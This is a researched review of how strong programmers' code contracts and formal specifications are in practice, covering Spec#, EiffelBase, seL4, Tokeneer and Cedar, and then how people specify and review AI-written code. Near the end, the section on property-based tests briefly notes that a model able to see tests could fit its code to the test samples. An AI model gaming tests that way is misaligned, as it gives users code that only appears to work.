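The popularity of different features in Spec# fits this explanation. Almost all users liked its non-null types, which took little effort and ruled out a common error, though converting old code was troublesome. Full verification was less popular. Programmers were often very enthusiastic after seeing a demonstration, but then ran into difficulties with their own programs, which the team calls "post-installation depression".

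A strong postcondition can also create much more work than writing the postcondition itself. A static verifier needs loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true on each pass through a loop. Barnett and colleagues found that Spec# could often infer these, especially in methods that had no postcondition. Programmers probably have to supply more of them by hand as their postconditions get closer to specifying exactly what a method computes.

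This is testimony from people who built a tool and watched others use it, not a measurement of effort. It makes stopping at null checks look sensible, but whether it is depends on how many bugs stronger contracts would find. Typing effort seems to be only part of the explanation, since the two developers in the sessions could insert a contract with one click and still chose mostly presence checks. Even with one click, somebody has to read the contract, judge it and keep it up to date, and the Mishra Reader developer gave "code bloat" as one of his reasons for turning down valid suggestions.

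Schiller and colleagues also suggest that null checks use up the time and space that developers are willing to spend on contracts, but the Kotlin apps give this idea little support.

### Limits of the checkers and the cost of running checks

A rich contract can even make a developer worse off. The Code Contracts static checker did not track individual elements of a collection. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a method that adds an entry to a dictionary. A good postcondition would require all the old entries to still be there, but the checker couldn't prove this and issued a warning. The developer could switch off the warning for that contract, but might then have to write simpler contracts as well, or tell the checker to assume facts that it couldn't prove. A null check caused far less trouble, and the checker could use it.

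Of the four projects, only the Labs Framework used the static checker. Mishra Reader's team found it slow and said it gave too many false warnings. It wasn't ready when Quick Graph's developer was adding contracts, and the Sando developer didn't know it existed.

The two projects that used their contracts with other tools, the Labs Framework with the static checker and Quick Graph with the test generator Pex, had the highest shares of application-specific clauses. Schiller and colleagues see two possible reasons. Richer contracts may be useful or necessary for the tools, or developers who like such tools may also like writing contracts. Four projects are too few to tell which is right. The reason is clearer for the frame conditions in the Labs Framework, which its developer wrote for the static checker.

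Running time is a good explanation for some missing contracts, such as the precise invariants that Quick Graph's developer left off by default. The Spec# team found it impractical to check everything at run time and dropped the checks on frame conditions. But running time can't explain why programmers leave out conditions that are quick to check, such as `balance = old balance + amount`, which takes one addition and one comparison.

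The two developers' answers also suggest that running time wasn't decisive. The Mishra Reader developer gave it as a reason for refusing valid contracts, but he still refused when the interviewer asked whether he would add them if the checks could be switched off. The Sando developer already switched off contract checking in released versions, yet he still chose mostly presence checks.

### Notation, training and public boundaries

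Contracts about results are wordier in C# than contracts about arguments. A precondition can name the argument directly, but a postcondition has to call special methods to refer to the result or to an old value. This can make contracts hard to read, as in Quick Graph, although a developer can shorten them by moving the condition into a separate method. Awkward notation probably discourages some postconditions in C#. It is a poor general explanation, though, because programmers who used JML rarely wrote quantifiers even though JML provides them.

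Some direct evidence suggests that training matters. The Sando project adopted Code Contracts after one of its main contributors saw a webinar, and its developers used them like ordinary argument checks and assertions. They never used the special methods for postconditions, and the developer interviewed wasn't familiar with them. The Spec# team also reports that their system was hard to learn and that non-experts didn't know how to respond to its error messages.

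Some apparent lack of skill may be due to the tools. In *Reducing the Usability Barrier to Specification and Verification*, Schiller (2014) points out that static checkers commonly report only that a program satisfies a clause, that it doesn't, or that the result is unknown, with little explanation. He built VeriWeb, a web-based tool that divides the work into small tasks, such as writing the preconditions of one method, and checks each clause against recorded runs of the program. Relatively unskilled freelancers were more productive at writing verified specifications with VeriWeb than with a traditional interface. This is good evidence that a better tool can make up for some lack of skill, though people may still choose not to write such specifications in their own projects.

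The last explanation is that some developers, including the Mishra Reader developer, think contracts belong only where one part of a program meets another. His team wrote no contracts for private methods because the public methods had already checked any data from outside. That is a reasonable way to protect a component from its callers, but Schiller and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit the team's stated purpose of finding bugs in concurrent code, which can arise between private methods after all the arguments have passed their checks. The view also explains only where developers put contracts, not how strong they make them, since a public method can have a strong postcondition too.

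### Inability or choice

The clearest evidence that programmers sometimes choose not to write strong contracts comes from the developers of the verification tools Boogie and Dafny. They certainly know how to write them, so lack of training can't explain why their postconditions mostly seem to require little more than a non-null result. Similarly, Quick Graph contains disabled invariants, and a Gobo programmer left the rule for `nxor` as a comment. Each of these programmers knew the stronger condition, or could easily have worked it out, and apparently decided that it wasn't worth checking.

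The evidence is mixed on whether less specialized programmers were unable to write such conditions or chose not to. The Sando developer didn't know about some of the features he needed, which is closer to inability, though he could presumably have learned them. The Mishra Reader developer described his reasons as choices, but he also said he sometimes lacked the context to tell whether a suggestion about an object's fields was valid. Rejecting a complicated condition because you can't tell whether it is true reflects a limitation, but it is also a sensible precaution.

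The sessions therefore count against the idea that developers write simple contracts only because nothing better occurs to them. They don't rule out that richer conditions are too hard to judge, and the students' errors make that quite plausible. The sessions also involved only two people, who used an unfamiliar tool and added contracts as a separate task instead of while writing or debugging code. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to offer developers rich conditions already known to be correct, with a checker that can use them, and count how many the developers keep.

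## What complete specifications find and what they cost

Stopping at simple contracts makes sense if stronger ones would find few extra bugs or take too long to write. Polikarpova and colleagues measured both on 21 classes from EiffelBase, the Eiffel library that contains `merge_right`. They ran an automatic testing tool against the library's existing contracts, then replaced most of these with nearly complete ones and ran the tool again. The original contracts exposed 48 real faults in the code and the stronger ones exposed 103. Writing the new contracts took about five weeks.

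### Contracts built on a model

The researchers call their method model-based contracts, because the contracts describe each routine by what it does to the class's model. The linked list's model includes a sequence. A mathematical set can model a set class, and a map from keys to values can model a table. The contracts remain ordinary, executable Eiffel, because the researchers supplied a library of classes for sequences, sets, bags, maps and relations. Each specified class also needs a function that computes the model from the real data, for example by walking a linked list and returning its elements as a sequence.

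The array routine `force` shows the difference this makes. It puts a value v at position i and extends the array if i is out of bounds. If an array has positions 1 to 3 and a program forces v into position 6, positions 4 and 5 should hold a default value. When the model is a map from positions to values, a complete postcondition has to specify the old values at 1 to 3, the default at 4 and 5, and v at 6. The code had an off-by-one error that could leave one of the in-between elements uninitialized. The library's postcondition, `item (i) = v`, covered only the element at position i, so the faulty code satisfied it.

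Frame conditions take little extra writing because a tool expands short annotations such as `modify sequence` into full conditions. The generated conditions exposed 11 of the faults.

Class invariants can also connect the model to private data. In the linked list, for instance, a private field refers to the last cell, and an invariant requires that cell to hold the last element of the sequence. Such clauses made up 46% of the new invariants. They expose damage to an object's internal structure that users might not notice until much later.

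### The same code, tested twice

The 21 classes had 17,841 lines and 1,033 public routines. The researchers did not change the code and kept nearly all of the preconditions. AutoTest, the testing tool, uses preconditions to decide which randomly generated calls are valid, so changing them would have changed the tests as well as the checks. They changed the preconditions of only 12 routines, which insert nodes into trees, because the original preconditions let a program link the nodes into a loop.

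AutoTest ran 30 sessions of 80 minutes on each class with each set of contracts, and matching sessions started from the same random seed. The sessions totaled 1,680 hours and nearly 87 million test cases.

| Faults exposed | Ordinary contracts | Stronger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Real faults that the other contracts did not expose | 7 | 62 |
| Failures on objects that were already damaged | 12 | 1 |
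| Errors in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |

The two sets shared 41 real faults, for a total of 110 different ones. The researchers reported all 110 to the Eiffel developers, who confirmed 107 as bugs to fix. The 62 faults that only the stronger contracts exposed are the best measure of what the ordinary contracts missed. More testing with the ordinary contracts would not have found these faults, because those contracts could not detect them.

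Four of the seven faults in the other direction disappeared because of the stricter tree preconditions, and two because a different failure now came first. The last disappeared because a function that computes a model accidentally repaired the damaged object. The researchers conclude that none of the seven shows an inherent weakness in strong contracts. That seems fair, but the accidental repair shows that elaborate contracts contain code that can have bugs too.

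The ordinary contracts had 15 errors and the stronger ones had none, but the researchers had already spent about a week testing and correcting the stronger ones, so the comparison doesn't show that complete contracts are easier to get right. They also relaxed a stronger contract whenever it ruled out behaviour that the comments, the ordinary contracts and general knowledge of data structures did not clearly forbid. This prevented false alarms, but it may have hidden some real faults where nobody had written down what the code should do.

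The stronger contracts also made failures easier to trace. A set must not contain duplicates, but the `replace` routine of the linked set could introduce one. The ordinary invariant allowed this, so the failure appeared only when the program later called `remove`, which was correct but deleted only one of the two copies. With the stronger invariant, AutoTest reported the failure in `replace` instead.

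The stronger contracts exposed more faults in only 12 of the 21 classes. Two queue classes had the same two faults with either kind of contract, and seven iterator classes had none. The biggest increases were for two kinds of set, from 7 to 24 in one and from 9 to 34 in the other, although some of these faults are in code that several classes share. Sets inherit much of their code from lists, where order matters, so the library treated two sets with the same elements in a different order as unequal. The ordinary postcondition didn't expose this error because it required only that equal sets have the same size and that equality work in both directions.

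Most of the improvement came from postconditions, which accounted for 11% of the violations with the ordinary contracts and 42% with the stronger ones. The share for class invariants was 33% both times. A typical session with the stronger contracts was ahead within two seconds to five minutes, depending on the class.

### The price of the stronger contracts

The stronger contracts had 1,819 clauses, hardly more than the 1,796 in the ordinary ones, plus 289 short annotations that mostly list what a routine may change. A study that counted clauses would therefore have missed most of the difference. Counting tokens (names, numbers and symbols) gives a better idea of the extra writing:

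| Tokens | Ordinary contracts | Stronger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | 1,514 | 1,696 |
| Postconditions | 5,410 | 11,837 |
| Class invariants | 1,508 | 1,587 |
| Added annotations | none | 1,893 |
| Functions that compute models | none | 2,268 |
| Total | 8,432 | 19,281 |
| Ratio of specification to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

For comparison, the researchers cite 0.4 to 1.0 lines of tests per line of code in projects that write tests first, and 1.5 to 9 units of specification per unit of code in correctness proofs. Complete contracts used only for testing therefore take up about as much text as a good test suite.

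The work took one person-month, plus a person-week for the preliminary tests. Polikarpova and colleagues report a rate of about four defects per person-day, but this includes the faults that the ordinary contracts also exposed. Counting only the 62 new faults, the rate is about two and a half per day, which is still a lot for a library that people had used for more than 20 years.

AutoTest ran 44.4 million test cases with the stronger contracts and 42.5 million with the ordinary ones in the same amount of time. The researchers had expected the stronger contracts to slow the tests, because a single check may have to walk through a whole list to build its sequence. One possible reason they didn't is that random tests mostly create small data structures. A program with a million-element list would have to repeat that walk at every checked call, so the result doesn't mean that a company could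 leave these contracts on in a finished product.

### A student's contracts for a C# library

In a smaller experiment, a bachelor's student spent eight hours learning the method and about 50 hours applying it to nine classes of DSA, an open-source C# library of data structures. The library had 133 public routines and no contracts. The student wrote 143 postcondition clauses, 23 invariant clauses and only six preconditions, probably because the library already threw exceptions for bad arguments. The researchers inspected the contracts and judged them about as correct and complete as their own. The testing tool Pex then found nine faults in about 12 hours.

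This is the best evidence that the method doesn't require an expert, but it comes from only one student, who worked under the method's inventors. The library also had no ordinary contracts for comparison, and its developers never confirmed the nine faults. The ratio of specification to code was 0.9, about twice the ratio in Eiffel, which the researchers attribute largely to the wordy C# notation.

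### Old code, neat models and expert specifiers

Data structures suit this method unusually well because programmers broadly agree on what a list or a set should do, and mathematics already has objects that match them. For classes that represent something like a cash machine or a flight scheduler, Polikarpova and colleagues suggest using models to write partial but useful contracts. This seems to imply that complete contracts would be harder to write for these classes, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

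The people who designed the method also wrote the main set of contracts, and they were trying to make it complete. The library's developers had written theirs for everyday use. The experiment therefore shows what an expert, rather than an average programmer, can add to reasonable contracts in five weeks.

EiffelBase had been in use for two decades, so users had presumably found many of its obvious bugs. New code should have more bugs that simple contracts can expose, so stronger contracts might not double the total found. But new code should also have more subtle bugs, so the number that only a complete contract would expose could be higher too.

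Carlo Furia, one of the researchers, later used the same data to study how the bugs were spread over the classes (*Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering*, 2016). He did not test again whether the stronger contracts were better, because he considered the original analysis convincing. He found that a small share of the classes had most of the bugs. He also estimated the total number of bugs in each class, including those the tests had missed. Trees and linked stacks had the most for each public routine, and the two types of list had the fewest. Furia's explanation is that programmers use lists more, so the lists have had more testing and fixes. This is plausible, but he didn't measure how much people used each class.

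The estimated totals depend on Furia's assumption that testing with ordinary contracts exposes between 15% and 50% of the bugs in a class, and that testing with strong contracts exposes between 70% and 95%. Because these ranges are assumptions, they are not evidence that strong contracts expose most bugs.

### The seL4 kernel

Some projects go beyond testing and prove that their code meets a near-complete specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that isolates programs from one another and controls their access to the hardware). In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires.

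Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports in *Proof Statistics* a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every step. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in less than ten. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the proof files to around 500,000 lines.

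The abstract specification had about 4,900 lines and took roughly four person-months, a little over 1% of the total effort. Most of the work on the proof went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, including one that requires every reference the kernel might follow to lead to an object of the right type.

The group found 160 bugs in the C code. They found 16 through testing and student projects before its proof had properly started, and the other 144 during the proof. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

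The proof also led to changes in the specifications. The team first compared the abstract specification with a more detailed one, and made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the detailed one. About half of the changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. When the team later compared the detailed specification with the C code, they found 34 restrictions in the code that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. The specifications had left these out, even though the people who wrote them knew the system extremely well.

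A proof doesn't remove the need for tests. The seL4 project keeps functional and performance tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

### Tokeneer, a program in SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the language Ada, with contracts that a tool can prove. The US National Security Agency commissioned the company Praxis to use it for part of Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area by checking a visitor's security card and fingerprint. The agency wanted to measure what such rigorous development costs. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people worked on the project part-time for a year, for a total of 260 person-days.

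The core of the program has 9,939 lines of Ada and 16,564 lines of annotations and comments. The contracts specify far less than the second number suggests, because it includes ordinary comments, and many SPARK annotations describe only which data flows where. A separate document of about 100 pages describes the system's behaviour in full, in English and in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. The specification phase took 31 days, or 12% of the effort, while coding and proving the core took 75 days.

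Even this specification was incomplete by a strict definition, because it deliberately left some choices open, such as, in some cases, which of several possible actions the system should take first. A more detailed design, also in Z, settled these choices. The team proved certain properties of the code with SPARK's tools and tested the code against the detailed design. King (1999) describes an earlier SPARK project that had about 500 pages of proof in Z, and for which the tools generated over 9,000 conditions to prove about the code.

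Somebody still had to decide whether the specification described the system the agency wanted. No reviewer both knew the subject fully and was fluent in Z, so a few people who knew the subject worked with one person who could read the notation easily. Barnes and colleagues say this worked well, and that people can learn to read Z adequately in a few days if the English text beside it is good. Learning to write it well takes longer, so someone could review a complete specification without being able to write one.

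In 2006 Barnes and colleagues reported no defects since delivery, and AdaCore later gave the number as four. Either figure is very low for almost 10,000 lines of code. However, both come from organizations with an interest in the method, and a small demonstration project probably shows it at its best. Most SPARK projects don't need to go this far. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* sets out five levels of assurance based on users' experience, with full proof of what a program does at the top.

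### Cedar's model and its production code

Amazon has found a way to use a complete specification that takes less work. Cedar is its language for writing policies, which are rules about who may do what in an application. A policy might let the owner of a to-do list edit it, or forbid interns from creating new lists. When somebody tries to do something, a component called the authorizer checks the request against the policies and returns "allow" or "deny".

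*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how the team wrote Cedar's main components twice. The production version is written in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and optimized for speed. The other version, the model, is a much shorter program in Lean, a language for writing proofs, and serves as the specification. Its central rule is that a request is allowed if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. The model is complete because it gives exactly one answer for each request.

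| Lines | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | not applicable |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |

The proofs cover the model, not the Rust code. They show, for example, that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one. The longest proof concerns the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. To check that the Rust code matches the model, the team runs both on millions of random policies, requests and sets of data every day and compares the results. This testing is much weaker than a proof, but it lets the team write normal, fast Rust code, which tools could not yet verify on this scale.

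The proofs led the team to four bugs in the validator. One, in the model, could make the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input. Testing found another 21 bugs, ten by comparing the two versions and 11 through general checks, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

The Rust code was not always at fault. In one case, the model wrongly rejected the valid network address "::". In another, the model and the Rust code measured text length in different units. Neither was clearly wrong, because nobody had decided which unit Cedar should use, and the team dropped the feature to avoid confusing users. A second, independently written version can therefore expose a question that the specifiers never considered, if its writers happened to answer it differently.

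Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Six were in areas the tests did not cover, such as badly formed policies, and three needed inputs that the tests failed to generate.

Once specialists have defined the language this precisely, other people can use their work to check policies. *Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates questions about policies into logical formulas, which take an average of 75 milliseconds to produce and solve. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses Cedar's tools to check policies written by a language model, and sends any failures back to the model for repair. Given a formal statement of what each policy had to achieve, the system produced a policy that met the statement for all 221 tasks in one benchmark. In another set of 200 cases, each with a known correct policy, 89% of its policies were equivalent to the correct one, compared with 66% when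 the same model wrote them directly. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that satisfying a formal target is easier than making sure the target is right.

### High stakes, specialists and narrow interfaces

A serious bug in seL4, Tokeneer or Cedar could give someone unauthorized access to data or a place. The alternatives to proof are also expensive in such fields. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high level, which would come to about $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance than proof. Most software doesn't go through such certification, so proof wouldn't save that cost.

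All three projects relied on specialists. The seL4 project had a verification team, Praxis had its own method for building low-defect software, and nine of the 13 people who wrote the Cedar paper worked at Amazon Web Services, some of them alongside university researchers. Proof seems to need specialists more than specification does, since the student working on DSA learned to write near-complete contracts in a day. The projects also all succeeded, so they don't show how often less specialized teams try the same thing and give up.

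Each system also has a narrow, clearly defined interface. Cedar's authorizer, for example, takes a request, some policies and some data, and returns one of two answers. The interface doesn't have to be fixed from the start, since the Cedar language was still changing while the team wrote its model. But a specification stays useful for longer if the interface is stable. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes moving the program to a newer version of SPARK about 15 years after Praxis wrote it.

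Stability matters most when there is a proof to maintain. The seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, which took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. They also changed how programs reply to one another's messages. That change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took about a person-year.

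## What people write when they specify AI-written code

A person can specify AI-written code by leaving standing instructions for the model, writing a formal specification that the code must satisfy, approving one that a model drafted, or writing tests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover all four, but unevenly. A brief search found no experiment in which developers wrote their own postconditions for code that a model had produced. The closest evidence comes from people who wrote specifications for benchmarks, which are sets of problems for comparing models.

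### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a tool in which a language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. Developers can leave instructions in a text file that the agent loads at the start of each session. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 8,370 open-source repositories to which coding agents had contributed. They found 2,303 of these files, for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, in 1,925 of the repositories (23%).

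Two people read a random sample of 332 files and gave each file at least one of 16 labels. They agreed on 80% of the labels, and a third person helped settle the rest.

| Type of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| System overview | 59.0% |
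| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% |
| Documentation and references | 26.8% |
| Debugging | 25.3% |
| The agent's role | 24.1% |
| Deployment and operation | 18.4% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |
| Project management | 5.4% |

*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), an earlier study of Claude Code files, similarly found the most emphasis on building and running, followed by implementation details and architecture.

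The testing instructions are mostly about how to test. One file gives the commands and running times for two sets of tests, and includes a request for tests that use the application as a person would. These instructions get the agent to check its work, but the expected results are in the tests, which the agent may also have written.

None of the 16 labels is for what the code should compute, such as `balance = old balance + amount`. Some files may still contain rules of this type, such as a rule that no account may fall below its minimum balance, but the researchers merged an early label for business logic into the system overview and didn't count such rules separately. A few instructions resemble frame conditions, such as one file's instruction to preserve the names and arguments of public functions.

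Developers would also normally put the results they require from a particular task in a prompt or a bug report, since an instruction file applies to the whole project. The study therefore shows how developers prepare an agent for a project, not how they specify a function. It also doesn't separate text written by people from text written by models. One file includes an instruction for agents to update it whenever they learn something useful, so models have probably written some of this text.

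The files change often, whereas contracts mostly stay the same when the code changes. Depending on the tool, between 59% and 67% of the files changed in more than one commit. The researchers read 100 of these commits and found that 66 added instructions and 32 revised them, while deletions were much rarer. They think developers add instructions as new needs come up.

### Measuring strength with altered programs

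Many researchers measure the strength of a formal specification with mutation testing rather than by counting clauses, which is unreliable. A tool makes copies of a program, each with one small alteration, and a verifier tries to prove each copy against the original specification. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that fail verification.

For example, a tool could alter the line `balance = balance + amount` in the bank account's deposit routine in four ways:

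| Altered line | `balance >= old balance` | `balance = old balance + amount` |
|---|---|---|
| `balance = balance - amount` | rejects | rejects |
| `balance = balance + amount + 1` | accepts | rejects |
| line deleted | accepts | rejects |
| `balance = amount + balance` | accepts | accepts |

The weaker postcondition scores 25% and the stronger one 75%. The last alteration doesn't change the result, so no postcondition that accepts the original program could reject it. Even a complete specification can therefore score below 100%.

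*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied this method to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts and a static verifier. The tool made 118,458 altered programs. The average score, excluding altered programs that were invalid or took too long to verify, was 82%, and the middle half of the programs scored between 76% and 96%. The 794 programs include both human-written and model-generated code, so the 82% doesn't describe human specifications alone. About half of the 2,747 routines had no postcondition, although Dafny programmers commonly leave postconditions off functions.

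A person still has to find out why an altered program survived. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files, all in routines with postconditions. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program and 77 exposed weak specifications, only five in total. They couldn't decide about the other 50.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) looked for proof instead of a score. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one result for some input. Their definition of strong is close to the definition of completeness in *Specifying Reusable Components*, but it also rules out self-contradictory postconditions.

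The tool shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove that two calls with the same input must return the same result. Dafny relies only on the called method's contract, so the proof succeeds only if that contract determines the result. The tool shows that a specification is weak by finding an altered version of the program that also satisfies it, and an input for which the two versions return different results.

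One of their examples is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. A model wrote its specification, in which the only postcondition is a range check, `result >= 0`. The tool replaced the whole method with a line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it, even though the right answer is 462 for a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up, with a maximum step of one unit.

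The proofs also showed that mutation scores can mislead. The tool calculated scores for 324 methods that it couldn't classify by proof, and the researchers later found proofs for these in other ways. Of the 72 strong specifications among them, 61 had scored below 100%, and 21 of the 252 weak ones had scored 100%. These were the hardest cases, so the score is probably more reliable for ordinary ones.

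### Specifications that people wrote for models to satisfy

The CLEVER benchmark comes closest to showing how well people specify code that a model will write. It has 161 problems, each with an English description of a function and a human-written formal specification in Lean. A model must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the human one, then write the code and prove that it satisfies the human specification.

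In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the benchmark. An agent that couldn't prove its specification matched the human one had to report why. It could report an error if either specification contradicted the description or the test cases, and the researchers asked for an argument or a counterexample. The researchers then inspected the output of the most successful agent, Claude, and combined its results.

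The agents judged 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in CLEVER arguably wrong. In another 13 problems, the description had a second reasonable reading that the human-written specification excluded. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted them all. Their review makes the figure of about 50% much more credible than the agents' count alone.

However, a specification can be wrong without being too weak, since it may also reject correct code or require the wrong result. Sosso and colleagues cite a study in which Feng and colleagues used automated tests to look for faults in the same benchmark. Those tests flagged only 18 problems, but in 16 of them the postcondition was too loose. The very different totals in the two studies suggest that the number of known errors depends heavily on how thoroughly people check.

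The results also differed between agents on whether the human specifications were too loose. In the first run, Claude's specification and the human one reflected different but reasonable readings of 22 descriptions. Claude's was stronger in 15 of these cases and weaker in only one. GPT-5.4's was stronger in four cases and weaker in 12. Sosso and colleagues do see a tendency towards looseness in the human specifications, such as leaving open what happens for invalid inputs. That isn't always a fault, because a precondition also leaves this open.

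CLEVER is also an unusual case because its writers were translating short descriptions from an existing benchmark into Lean and had no program of their own that depended on those specifications. A developer might know the requirements better but would probably know much less Lean.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a smaller check. In vericoding, a model writes code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. The researchers inspected five randomly chosen solved problems for each combination of language and source. The languages were Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may be less common among the unsolved problems. The figures also combine several sources and don't separate out the specifications written by people.

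Specialists have left similar gaps in real systems. Silva and colleagues describe a study by Fonseca and colleagues that examined IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. A bank running code with such a change could take a payment twice. Silva and colleagues also cite a tool called IronSpec, which exposed ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. People wrote both IronFleet's code and its specification, so this kind of omission can happen even when no model writes the code.

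### Specifications that a model drafted and a person approved

Some benchmarks contain model-written specifications that no person reviewed. *VERINA* (2025) contrasts its own human-verified problems with one such benchmark, FVAPPS, which has 4,715 Lean programs. Results from these benchmarks describe what models write, so they aren't evidence about what people would write or approve.

Dafny-Synthesis does include human judgements. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 wrote the programs and their specifications, and people then labelled each specification according to whether it captured the task. Silva and colleagues compared 218 of these labels with their proofs. Their totals imply the following table:

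| Human label | Proved strong | Proved weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 166 | 19 |
| Weak | 1 | 32 |

About 10% of the specifications that people labelled strong were weak. The reviewers missed 19 of the 51 weak specifications, or 37%. This may overstate their mistakes slightly, because a task can have several acceptable answers, and a specification that allows all of them is weak by this definition but still right. The reviewers also labelled one strong specification weak. They had a point, because the only result it allowed was not the one the task asked for.

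Labels that no person had checked were much less accurate. In VeriEquivBench, a model wrote the specifications, and the labels came from the instructions the model had received. Silva and colleagues examined the files with only one method and proved that 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" (70%) were weak. The two sets have different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that human review removes many weak specifications, though it misses some.

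Four of the five weak specifications that Amaral and colleagues found by hand also came from model-generated programs, and three of these have the same gap. In one, the program should return the elements that two arrays have in common. The postcondition requires every returned element to be in both arrays but doesn't require every common element to be returned, so an empty list always passes. The people who had studied these programs before had noticed only one of the four, although another research group had found two more.

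*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of approval in an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers saw short functions, each with a postcondition drafted by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the postcondition was correct, meaning that it never rejected a right result.

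They recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate. The students who judged Daikon's conditions had similar trouble with incorrect ones.

English explanations of the postconditions didn't help overall. Explanations that left out part of a postcondition led to more mistakes than accurate ones did, and made the programmers more confident than having no explanation.

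In follow-up sessions, ten other programmers each judged five postconditions while thinking aloud. They used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Readers may therefore not look for a counterexample to a postcondition that seems plausible, because nothing makes them suspect it.

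These accuracy figures don't show how well people notice weak postconditions, because a postcondition that accepted almost anything would count as correct. One example postcondition in the paper is both too weak and incorrect. It is for a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The postcondition checks nothing when the function answers no, so code that always answered no would pass. It also ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it rejects the right answer when the only close pair is the same number twice.

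The programmers rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, the ratings rose only slightly with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The link is real but too weak to justify relying on a single programmer's rating.

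An expert with more specialized knowledge may do better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher on the team who had experience with Lean reviewed 300 problems without help from a model. The team also tried to prove theorems about the same problems. Together, the two methods found 14 errors in the specifications. The review alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found three. In the nine cases that only the review found, a proof had already shown that the postcondition agreed with an executable version, but both versions contained the same mistake.

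### Property-based tests

A property-based test states a condition that must hold for many inputs, and a tool generates the inputs. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function, which must reorder a list so that each element is no greater than the next. The tool tests this postcondition on samples instead of proving it. Like any postcondition, it can easily be incomplete. If the test checked the order but not whether the output had the same elements as the input, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

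A deposit function that always adds 50 would pass a unit test that deposits 50 into an account holding 100. A property-based test that tries many amounts and requires `balance = old balance + amount` would soon catch the bug, but one that requires only `balance >= old balance` never would. *Hypothesis-awkward* points out that property-based tests also prevent anyone from fitting the code to the samples, because the samples don't exist until the test runs. This matters for AI-written code if the model can see the tests.

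The search for studies of property-based tests that people wrote for AI-written code found none. Related work leaves open what properties people would choose:

- *Teralizer* (2025) describes a tool that turns existing unit tests into property-based tests and uses altered programs to see whether the new tests catch more faults. The tool derives the general properties, so a person doesn't have to think of them.
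- *Etna* (2026) also uses altered programs, but its researchers chose alterations that each violate a stated property. This measures how well a testing tool finds revealing inputs, and it can't expose anything that the properties omit.
- *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) has a model write the tests. People wrote its instructions, which warn against testing mathematical properties that the code never claimed to have.

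The instructions in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* also allow tests of libraries with only one or two main functions, such as parsers, to check only that valid inputs don't cause a crash. Such a test is weaker than a presence check on the result, because a parser that returned nothing would pass.

### Tests that reject correct code

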